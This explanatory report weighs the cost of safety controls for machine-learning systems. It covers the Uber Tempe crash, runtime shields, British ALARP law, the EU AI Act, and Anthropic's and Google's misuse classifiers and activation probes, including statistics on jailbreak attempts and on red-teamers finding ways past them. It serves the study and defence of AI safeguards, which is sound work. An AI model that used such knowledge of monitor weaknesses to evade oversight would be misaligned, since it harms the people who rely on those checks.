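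False alarms can also be dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a monitor that triggers too readily may cause unsafe behaviour in the wider system, and suggest simulating the whole system early in the design to check for this. An engineer who discovers the problem late may be tempted to delay the monitor's response or switch it off.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber had built a delay into its test cars' emergency response before one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a moment-by-moment account of the crash.

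The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, travelling at about 45 miles an hour at night. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

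Uber had designed the system to hold off braking for one second at this point. The company called this action suppression, and told investigators it was worried that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard or plan another path, and the human operator time to take over, although the system did not alert her when the delay began. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. After the delay, the design allowed maximum braking only if braking could prevent the collision altogether. By then it could not, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

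The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brake unit could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its own system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

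The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. Manheim (2018) argued in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* that human oversight is often impractical because machines act too fast for people to intervene. In Tempe, the difficulty was keeping someone attentive to a system that rarely required intervention. Speed was probably not the obstacle, since the NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

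Before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also removed action suppression and allowed maximum braking even when that would only make a collision less severe. Uber also put a second operator in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

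These changes weaken the technical explanation for the missing controls. The two braking systems had seemed incompatible, yet engineers got them working together within nine months once the company made it a priority. The evidence on false alarms is less clear, because although Uber reported no increase in them after it removed action suppression, it had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour and confined testing to a one-mile loop. The quicker response may have been workable only within these much tighter limits.

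### Shielding

Shielding is a form of monitoring that can work very well at low cost. A shield checks each action that an ML controller proposes and, if it cannot establish that the action is safe, replaces it with a safe one. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate the idea with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The shield lets the train accelerate only if

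x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

Here x is the train's position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate and T the longest time until the next check. The terms in T and T² give the distance the train covers if it accelerates until that check, and the last term gives the distance it then needs to stop. If the condition fails, the shield applies the brakes.

The same formula would also work for a depot vehicle. At 25 kilometres an hour, with an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a braking rate of 3 and a check every tenth of a second, the vehicle may accelerate only if it has about 9 metres of clear road ahead. A very basic computer can calculate this in far less than a millisecond.

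Feng and colleagues tested more elaborate shields, which begin cautiously and relax as they gather measurements, such as the slope of a train track. Shielding never added more than 15% to the running time during training. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding each other, a controller without a shield crashed 987 times on average during training and another 25 times in later tests. With the shield it never crashed, and its efficiency score was almost the same. In another task, in which a train had to carry goods repeatedly over a hill, the shield also prevented every crash but lowered the score from 8.3 to 7.0. A shield that could not relax lowered it to 5.5.

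Several features of these tests made the shield easier to build and run. All of the tests were simulations in which a few variables described each situation and the designers could write equations for how it would change. The designers did the difficult proofs beforehand, so the shield only had to evaluate a formula while the system ran. Their software proved 27 of the 32 necessary statements automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. Every task also had a safe fallback that the shield could use immediately.

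Manheim wrote in 2018 that such provable limits are possible only when engineers fully know the system's dynamics. Feng and colleagues relax that condition with shields that can estimate unknown quantities, but designers still have to state how those quantities may behave. They can reasonably do that for the slope of a railway line, but not for how a person in a dark coat appears to a camera.

At the depot, the shield could get the value of e from the pedestrian detector or from a laser scanner. If it used the detector, it would treat the road as clear whenever the detector missed a person, and would let the vehicle accelerate into them. If it used a laser scanner, it could stop for people the camera had missed, though it would also stop for an empty cardboard box. The calculation takes little compute, but catching the detector's misses depends on the depot being able to afford the scanner.

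## The view that a control may be refused only when its cost is out of proportion

In Britain, the depot's operator could not refuse the laser scanner just because it could not afford it. HSE, the workplace safety regulator, ignores a company's size and finances when it judges whether a control is reasonably practicable. It compares the control's cost with the risk it would remove, and the company must adopt the control unless the cost is far out of proportion to that risk.

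On this view, a company may lawfully leave out an expensive ML control only if the cost is out of proportion to the number of people the control would protect and how much danger they are in. The high cost of verification is therefore not enough by itself to justify leaving a control out.

### The Edwards case and gross disproportion

The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 English Court of Appeal case about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible". The mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". To be excused, the owner had to show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the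 greater the risk, the less weight the cost should have.

The money, time and trouble that Asquith named are close to the reasons Bloomfield and colleagues gave for leaving out ML controls. British law therefore accepts such reasons for refusing a control, but only if the party refusing it shows that they pass a threshold.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires safety measures "so far as is reasonably practicable", which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats as the same test as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). In a standard cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a measure only if the benefits outweigh the costs. Under ALARP, it must adopt the measure unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits, so a control can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five staff from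 bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

Between the extremes, a company can put both sides into pounds and divide:

cost of the control / value of the harm it prevents

If the result is above the disproportion factor, the company may refuse the control. Choosing the factor is difficult because HSE has no formula for it and the courts have given no authoritative guidance. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave in 1987 to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

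HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people and injure 340. Analysts expect such an explosion only about once every 100,000 years, and the plant will run for 25. Because the explosion is so unlikely, eliminating the risk is worth only £9,283 at 2003 values, which include £1,336,800 for each death. HSE thinks a company is unlikely to have to spend more than 10 times the benefit, even to prevent an accident this severe, so the most this company might have to spend is about £93,000.

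### Which costs count

A company may count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a control, training people to use it, and any lost production, but it must deduct any savings the control brings. If much of the cost comes from stopping work to fit the control, HSE expects the company to show that the cost would still be out of proportion if the control were fitted during planned maintenance. HSE also doesn't let a company inflate the cost by pricing a deluxe version of the control.

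These rules can change which of the depot's candidate controls looks expensive. Capping the vehicles' speed at walking pace needs almost no equipment, but the vehicles would move fewer pallets every day they ran. The operator could count that loss as a cost, and it might easily exceed the price of twelve laser scanners.

Companies sometimes reject a control for a whole system because of its total cost. HSE wants them to consider particular locations as well, since the same control may be reasonable where the risk is high or the work is cheap. The depot might refuse a site-wide speed cap but still have to cap speed at the busiest crossing. Limiting where a control is used works less well for an ensemble, because most of the cost may come from verifying the design, and the depot would have to pay for that even if it fitted the ensemble to only one vehicle.

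HSE also does not accept a cost-benefit analysis alone as proof that a risk is ALARP. A company cannot use one to justify an intolerable risk or evidently poor engineering, however high the cost of doing better. It also cannot use one to avoid relevant good practice, unless it shows that its alternative is at least as effective.

### Good practice where there is little of it

Good practice means the standards of control that HSE has accepted as satisfying the law for a given kind of case. HSE settles these standards in discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. It probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what a company does with good practice. A company that follows good practice rarely needs to work out costs and risks for itself, because the people who agreed the standard already did so.

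The depot would find plenty of established practice on keeping pedestrians away from moving vehicles, but much less on how many detectors should vote or how often a detector may miss someone. The gap is wider for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that engineers in other industries can derive safety requirements from settled regulations and standards, which frontier AI lacks.

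HSE warns that even a universal practice may fail to reduce risks enough, so using a single detector would not be good practice merely because every manufacturer sold vehicles with only one. If two careful operators installed ensembles, HSE would not require everyone else to do the same until it had assessed ensembles and recognised them as good practice. Its view can change as technology improves, so a control that the depot lawfully refuses this year may be compulsory in a few years.

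When a new technology has no good practice of its own, HSE expects the company to follow existing practice as far as it applies and then ask what more it could do. HSE presumes that the company will take these further measures. To refuse one, the company has to go back to first principles and compare the risk with the sacrifice. Common sense is often enough, but HSE says that a new technology with potentially serious consequences may need a formal cost-benefit analysis. Engineers working with ML will therefore need this analysis more often than other engineers, and they have worse data for it.

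### The ensemble in a small fleet and a large one

Invented figures for the ensemble show how the calculation works. Suppose that each vehicle has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone in a year, that an ensemble would halve this, and that the vehicles last ten years. With £2 million for each life, the benefit per vehicle is

1/10,000 × 1/2 × 10 × £2,000,000 = £1,000

With a disproportion factor of 3, the operator has to spend up to £3,000 per vehicle. The ensemble needs £2,000 of extra hardware in each vehicle, plus a one-off £400,000 to verify the design.

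| Vehicles | Cost of the ensemble | Most the operator has to spend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | £424,000 | £36,000 | May refuse |
| 50 | £500,000 | £150,000 | May refuse |
| 400 | £1,200,000 | £1,200,000 | Break-even |
| 1,000 | £2,400,000 | £3,000,000 | Must adopt |

The ensemble protects people equally well in every row, but a large fleet has to have it because its operator can spread the £400,000 over more vehicles. This is compatible with HSE's refusal to consider a company's size. The operator of 1,000 vehicles has to pay because its fleet endangers more people, whether or not the operator is rich.

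The cost also depends on who does the verifying. If the manufacturer verified the ensemble once and spread the cost over 1,000 vehicles sold to many sites, the cost per vehicle would be £2,400 instead of more than £35,000. The depot would then pay £28,800 for its twelve vehicles, which is below its £36,000 ceiling, so it would have to buy the ensemble. This assumes that evidence gathered elsewhere holds for the depot's light and roads, which the manufacturer would have to show.

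The break-even point of 400 vehicles depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Smallest fleet that must have the ensemble |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| Factor of 10 instead of 3 | 50 |
| Factor of 2 instead of 3 | None, however large |
| Risk of 3 in 10,000 | 58 |
| Risk of 1 in 30,000 | None, however large |
| Ensemble removes a fifth of the risk | None, however large |
| Future benefits discounted by 1.5% a year | About 520 |

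Where the answer is "none", the ceiling per vehicle is no higher than the £2,000 of hardware, so no fleet is large enough to recover the cost of verification. The factors of 2, 3 and 10 come from the rules of thumb that HSE's nuclear inspectors use. Staff and visitors share the depot's roads, so its operator could argue for more than one of these factors.

HSE says that some of these inputs may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the company has used the extreme value, HSE does not consider a result that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than this margin a compelling reason to refuse a control. The twelve-vehicle depot can still refuse, because its cost is 35 times the benefit and the disproportion factor is only 3. The operator of 50 vehicles can only just refuse, at 10 times the benefit. An operator with 100 vehicles would be below break-even and could refuse on the figures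 alone, but its cost is 6 times the benefit, only twice the disproportion factor, so HSE could reasonably ask it for better evidence.

None of this shows whether the risk is tolerable to begin with. Twelve vehicles, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of killing somebody, would cause a death about once in 830 years. If 100 people shared that risk equally, each would face about a 1 in 83,000 chance of death a year. If only ten people used the roads, each would face about 1 in 8,300. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that Britain's nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for a member of the public. By that standard the risk to the ten people would be too high, and the operator would have to reduce it whatever the cost. Yet the benefit of the ensemble comes to £12,000 in both cases, because the calculation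 uses the total number of expected deaths, however the risk is shared.

### Where the probabilities come from

The risk estimate is the weakest input. By the 3/p rule, the operator would need 30,000 vehicle-years without a death to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. The depot would take 2,500 years to accumulate that many, and even the fleet of 1,000 would take 30 years, three times as long as its vehicles last.

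Safety engineers usually break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each, rather than wait for deaths to count. At 100 encounters a day, a vehicle meets people 36,500 times a year. If its detector misses one person in a million, it will miss somebody about once in 27 years. The assumed risk of 1 in 10,000 would then be right if about one miss in 365 were fatal. But the depot has no records of how often a missed person steps aside, and it would need nearly seven years of driving just to support the miss rate. The claim that an ensemble halves the risk is no better supported, since the detectors may all miss people in dark coats.

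A supporter of the legal view can fairly reply that Asquith put the burden of proof on the party that wants to refuse, so an operator that cannot estimate the risk cannot use a calculation to escape the control. If its guesses run from 1 in 30,000 to 3 in 10,000, it should plan for the higher figure. This protects people from operators that would choose a low guess to avoid the control. But for any fleet of 58 vehicles or more, whether the operator may refuse then depends on which pessimistic figure it and HSE agree to use, and the calculation looks precise but adds little to their judgement.

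### A worked case with real data: weld radiographs

Engineers have better numbers when the ML component does a narrow task and the consequences are mostly financial. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, studied a model that checks X-ray images of welds for flaws. Welds hold together pipelines, bridges and pressure vessels, and a flaw can grow until the structure fails. The model classifies each image as showing no flaw, a crack, porosity (gas bubbles in the metal) or lack of penetration (the weld does not reach the full depth of the joint).

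The classifier labelled 231 of 246 test images correctly. Its dangerous mistakes were labelling two cracked welds and seven porous ones as sound. It found all 60 cases of lack of penetration.

The study compares three ways of inspecting welds. In manual inspection, a person examines every image at £350 each. In automated inspection, the company repairs whatever the model flags. In the hybrid, the model checks every image, and the inspector examines only the welds flagged for a crack or lack of penetration. Repairs cost between £500 and £3,000. An unrepaired lack of penetration leads to a failure that costs £97,500 on average. The study assumes half that cost for an unrepaired crack and a tenth for unrepaired porosity.

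| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Crack | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds, because very few of them incur the £350 fee and the inspector can cancel the most expensive unnecessary repairs, those for a wrongly reported crack or lack of penetration. Unnecessary porosity repairs still add to its cost, because porosity reports never reach the inspector. Manual inspection is cheapest for every kind of flaw, because under the hybrid the inspector never sees a cracked weld that the model has classified as sound. The cheapest choice for a whole project therefore depends on how many of its welds are sound. If the three flaws are equally common, it is the hybrid when more than about 84.5% of welds have no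 flaw.

Manual inspection does this well partly because Di Francesco and colleagues assume a perfect inspector. They call the assumption unrealistic and chose it to give the model the hardest test. With the study's cost figures, manual inspection of cracked welds would be more expensive than full automation if the inspector missed about 4% of cracks. The hybrid would also do worse, because it relies on the same inspector for the welds that the model flags.

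The model missed none of the 60 cases of lack of penetration, but the researchers did not conclude from so small a test that it never would. Their statistical method starts by treating all four answers as equally likely and then updates on the test results, which leaves a 1 in 64 chance that the model calls such a weld sound. At £97,500 per failure, that chance adds about £1,500 per weld and is the main reason the automated method looks worse than the inspector. A longer test could reverse the ranking. For a project with 100 such welds, the researchers calculate that perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107, so they would refuse further testing that cost more.

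HSE's rule would set a higher limit. Di Francesco and colleagues treat the risk as ALARP once further verification costs more than the benefit it brings. This is the ordinary cost-benefit rule, without a disproportion factor. With a factor of 3, the company would have to pay up to about £15,300 for testing. Three of the five authors give HSE as an affiliation, so even people close to the regulator can omit the bias towards safety when they turn the principle into a formula.

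### Europe and "as far as possible"

The European Commission has tried several times to keep cost out of decisions like these. It took Britain to the European Court of Justice over the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", which do not appear in the European directive on safety at work. HSE reports that the court upheld the British law on 14 June 2007. *Health and Safety* (2007), in New Law Journal, summarises the ruling as saying that the directive does not make employers liable for accidents that are not their fault, so Britain could limit their duty with these words. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish lawyers, found the judgment unusually obscure. The ruling allowed Britain to keep its test but did not oblige anyone else to adopt it.

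The Commission had more success with medical devices. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how the Commission objected in 2010 to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP. The 2012 European edition required manufacturers to reduce every risk as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. One trade article advised companies that wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document.

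In 2021 the Commission used "as far as possible" again in its draft of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, for systems classed as high-risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that the phrase was unworkable because a developer can always add one more measure. At the depot, the operator could keep cutting the speed until the vehicles stopped moving. Companies would have to stop somewhere, and if the law did not let them discuss cost, they would weigh it in private and justify the result by citing the "state of the art", which in practice might mean whatever the largest technology companies were doing. Fraser and Bello y Villarino mention Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted, to keep up with OpenAI.

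They proposed that the law let companies weigh costs openly, with a bias towards safety, and suggested ALARP as a possible "third way" between the Commission's wording and the European Parliament's.

They also set out a serious case for the stricter rule. To weigh costs against risks, somebody has to decide what a person's safety or privacy is worth, and an AI company has neither the training nor the public authority to do that. The company also saves money whenever it resolves a doubt in its own favour. A flat instruction to reduce risk as far as possible leaves much less room for such judgements, and makes clear to careless companies that the regulator will not accept excuses about cost. The EU's precautionary principle also supports the stricter rule, since it favours caution when the risks of a new technology are uncertain.

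The medical-device history only partly answers this case. It shows that the strict wording confused certifiers and that at least one adviser recommended keeping the economics out of sight. It doesn't show that devices became less safe, or that companies would calculate honestly if the law let them do so openly. The stronger objection is that, in practice, a company that must ignore cost has no stated reason to prefer a £2,000 control that saves many lives over a £400,000 control that saves very few, and its engineers don't have time for both.

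The EU settled on wording between the two positions. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the current text, requires developers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". A separate paragraph limits this duty to risks that they can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable"; the Parliament had wanted "reasonably judged to be acceptable".

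Article 9 does not mention money, so lawyers can disagree about whether a developer may refuse a control because of its cost. For a fleet of 50 vehicles, the ensemble is technically feasible, since it needs only more detectors and a bigger computer. On a literal reading, the developer would have to include it, spending £500,000 for a benefit of £50,000. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the rules for high-risk systems as a form of ALARP, under which developers reduce risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate. This would allow the developer to refuse the ensemble. Teichmann's reading is sensible, but the words "grossly disproportionate" are not in Article 9, and a court could decide otherwise.

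No court will have to decide soon, because the article does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and that the EU had only gained time. For now, European developers have almost no agreed practice to help them interpret the ambiguous sentence on which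 costs excuse a refusal.

### Harms too large to price

The depot's worst accident would kill a few people, and HSE's method puts a monetary value on that harm. Developers of frontier AI also worry about harms that nobody knows how to value in money. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm "would appear to be infinite".

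If the severity of a catastrophe were infinite, any control that lowered its chance at all would have an infinite benefit. The control's cost divided by that benefit would be zero, which is below every disproportion factor, so the developer could never refuse such a control. It would also have to accept the most effective control, which is not to build the model.

Feakins and colleagues instead think that ALARP eases the problem, because whoever is responsible for the risk can still decide that reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate and deploy the system. People can make that judgement in words, as they do for many ordinary hazards, but they can't get it from the calculation. Without the calculation, it is hard to see what the cost would be disproportionate to.

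Putting a finite price on the catastrophe is of limited help. Eight billion lives at £2 million each come to £16 quadrillion, so a control that lowered the chance of losing them by one in a billion would be worth £16 million, and one that lowered it by one in a million would be worth £16 billion. A developer could probably refuse a £1 billion control in the first case, where the cost is over 60 times the benefit, but would certainly have to adopt it in the second. Nobody can measure these probabilities for an AI model precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

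Koessler and colleagues reached a similar view of the evidence in 2024. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide directly whether a company may train or release a model. They recommend relying mainly on thresholds for what a model can do, which are easier to test, and using risk estimates to help set those thresholds. They also warn that a numerical limit on risk may tempt companies to produce low estimates. They leave open whether, and how much, the cost of a control should count.

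HSE's rule about intolerable risks may be more useful here than its rule about cost. A company has to reduce an intolerable risk or stop the activity, and nobody needs to calculate a ratio. Someone does have to set the limit above which a risk is intolerable, as American aviation regulators have done with one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to set such limits for frontier AI, and in 2024 they found no company that appeared to have a clear limit of its own.

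## The view that costs fall once engineers work on them

Many engineers expect ML controls to become cheaper. They think the judgment that a control is too expensive applies only at the time it is made, which is usually before anyone has had a strong reason to reduce the cost. If they are right, a team that treats the initial cost as permanent will leave out controls it could soon afford.

The best evidence for this view is that Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, cut the running cost of one control more than twentyfold in about a year. The control is a set of classifiers, machine-learning components that read conversations with Claude and block answers that would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

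### Anthropic's classifiers

The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for users' requests and another for Claude's answers. Anthropic generated their training examples from a written list of rules about what Claude may help with. In the company's tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they needed 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. That increase, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant.

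Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these two costs made the system less viable to deploy. They then built three more designs. The first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more compute. The second was a classifier cascade, and the third added linear probes to the cascade.

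| Design | Cost relative to the 2025 design | Implied addition to the model's computation | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers (2025) | 100% | 23.7% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150% | 35.6% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8% | 6.6% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probes (2026) | 3.5% | 0.8% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

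The third column comes from multiplying the second by 23.7%. For the final design,

0.035 × 23.7% = 0.83%

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a figure of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The two figures agree well, since the percentage also depends on how much computation the guarded model needs. Cunningham and colleagues' headline saving of 40 times compares the final design with the single classifier, which uses the most computation of the four designs. Compared with the 2025 design, the saving is about 29 times.

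The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the table lists the older design's refusal rate on production traffic as 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third. The final design also has a slightly higher refusal rate than the two before it. Its 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system evaluates real traffic without acting on the results.

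The cheaper design does not seem to be weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious weakness. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight test questions. But the rates in the table rest on very few findings (13, 2, 5 and 1), and a second finding against the final design would have made it look worse than the two before it. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the main testing programme found general ways past the cascade that had no probes, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

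### How a cascade saves computation

Most conversations with a language model have nothing to do with weapons, yet the single classifier used as much computation on a cake recipe as on a suspicious question about chemistry. In a cascade, a first stage that uses little computation checks every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. The first stage can err on the side of flagging, because a false alarm only uses some extra computation. The user gets a refusal only if the second stage also flags the conversation.

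Let the cost of running the second stage on all traffic be 1. In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounted for 0.33 of the 0.43 total, or 77%. Even if it had passed nothing on, the total would still have been 0.33. To save much more, the engineers had to reduce the first stage's 0.33.

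The two-stage cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier, and most of that saving came from routine engineering. The newer second-stage classifier alone was already three times cheaper than the old one, largely because the software that ran it had improved. Arranging the classifiers in two stages contributed a further factor of about two. This fits the view that costs fall, because routine improvements are likely for other controls too.

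### Linear probes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations, which the model normally uses and then discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

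Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. A high score means the conversation is probably harmful.

The probe is cheap because the model has already done the expensive part, computing the activations. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

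arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

A probe is trained on labels for whole conversations, but it has to judge each token as it appears so that it can stop an answer partway through. Harmful and harmless conversations may open with the same sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe's score on this harmless opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged the probe's output over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not block an answer. Each change helped, and using both helped most. The best probe let through about 1.4% of recorded attacks, almost as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model.

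In the final design, the probe runs on all traffic and passes about 5.5% to the second stage. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. For the conversations passed on, the system combines the probe's and the classifier's scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. This is an ensemble like the one on the depot's list, except that the probe adds almost no compute. The combination works better than either alone because their errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

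### Other developers

Google has had similar results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes spotted misuse better than language models did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing 8% of cases to a language model reduced errors further, although the measurements were too uncertain to show by how much.

Both results may depend on the content, since questions about making weapons may be unusually easy to recognise. Requests for help with cyberattacks are harder to recognise because defenders ask for much of the same help as attackers. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier on the activations of a language model doing long technical tasks. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%.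 With 64 people using the model at once, the classifier reduced the model's output by only 0.6%.

That 0.6% excludes the extra graphics processor that ran the classifier, a small expense for a data centre but a large one for somebody running a model on a single machine. The researchers also set both monitors to flag up to 5% of harmless activity, a hundred times the share that Anthropic's final design refuses. That rate would suit the first stage of a cascade but is much too high for blocking users outright. So the low computing overhead has carried over to a second kind of content, but the low rate of false alarms has not yet.

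Later adopters may also need less work to install a probe. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents free software for running probes inside the programs that serve language models to the public. Earlier tools for reading activations were made for research and did not work in those programs. A company can now start from Khatri's code, although it still needs a trained probe and access to the model's activations.

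OpenAI's costs have been much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) states that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. In safety reasoning, a language model reads a written policy and works out whether a piece of content breaks it. If 16% of all computation goes to safety, it adds

16/84 = 19%

to the rest, which is not far below the 23.7% that Anthropic's first classifiers added.

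In return, OpenAI can change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, and can apply the method to images and video as well as text. It says it often launches a model with strict policies and a lot of computation, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. It also uses small classifiers to choose which content needs the compute-heavy review, as in a cascade. The 16% is therefore probably close to a peak, although OpenAI gives no later figure. The statement also suggests that an overhead of about a fifth is not prohibitive, because OpenAI accepted nearly that much when it thought a launch needed it.

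### The US rule on automatic emergency braking

Anthropic chose to make its classifiers cheaper, but a regulator might force the same kind of work by requiring a control before most manufacturers can supply it. The United States has tried this with automatic emergency braking, which uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. This system does much the same job as the depot's pedestrian detector.

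Carmakers began with a voluntary agreement in 2016, when 20 of them promised to fit automatic braking to at least 95% of their cars and light trucks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, helped arrange the agreement. Its *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the carmakers have met the last target. The agreement required only modest performance. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 miles an hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles an hour, or by 5 miles an hour in both.

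The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, issued a much stricter rule in May 2024. It gave most carmakers until September 2029 to build cars that avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and brake for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year and estimated its benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs.

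The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule. Fox Business' *Automakers call for 'practically impossible' automatic emergency braking rule to be reconsidered* quotes the group's claim that the rule was "practically impossible with available technology". Its chief executive said the real issue was cost compared with benefit. The group put the extra cost at between $200 and $4,200 per vehicle. It also predicted that more sensitive systems would brake needlessly more often and cause rear-end collisions. The group's *Statement on NHTSA’s Rejection of Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2024) adds that the industry had already invested a billion dollars in the technology.

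NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) rejects most of these objections. American law allows the agency to set standards that force manufacturers to develop new technology, so a standard can be practicable even if no current car fully meets it. NHTSA said that one car it tested had met the requirements, although nobody had designed it to, and that it sold for less than the market average. The claim that it met the requirements may be slightly overstated, because the best car in the agency's 2023 tests still touched the vehicle ahead, at about 5 kilometres an hour or less, in three of five tests in which that vehicle braked.

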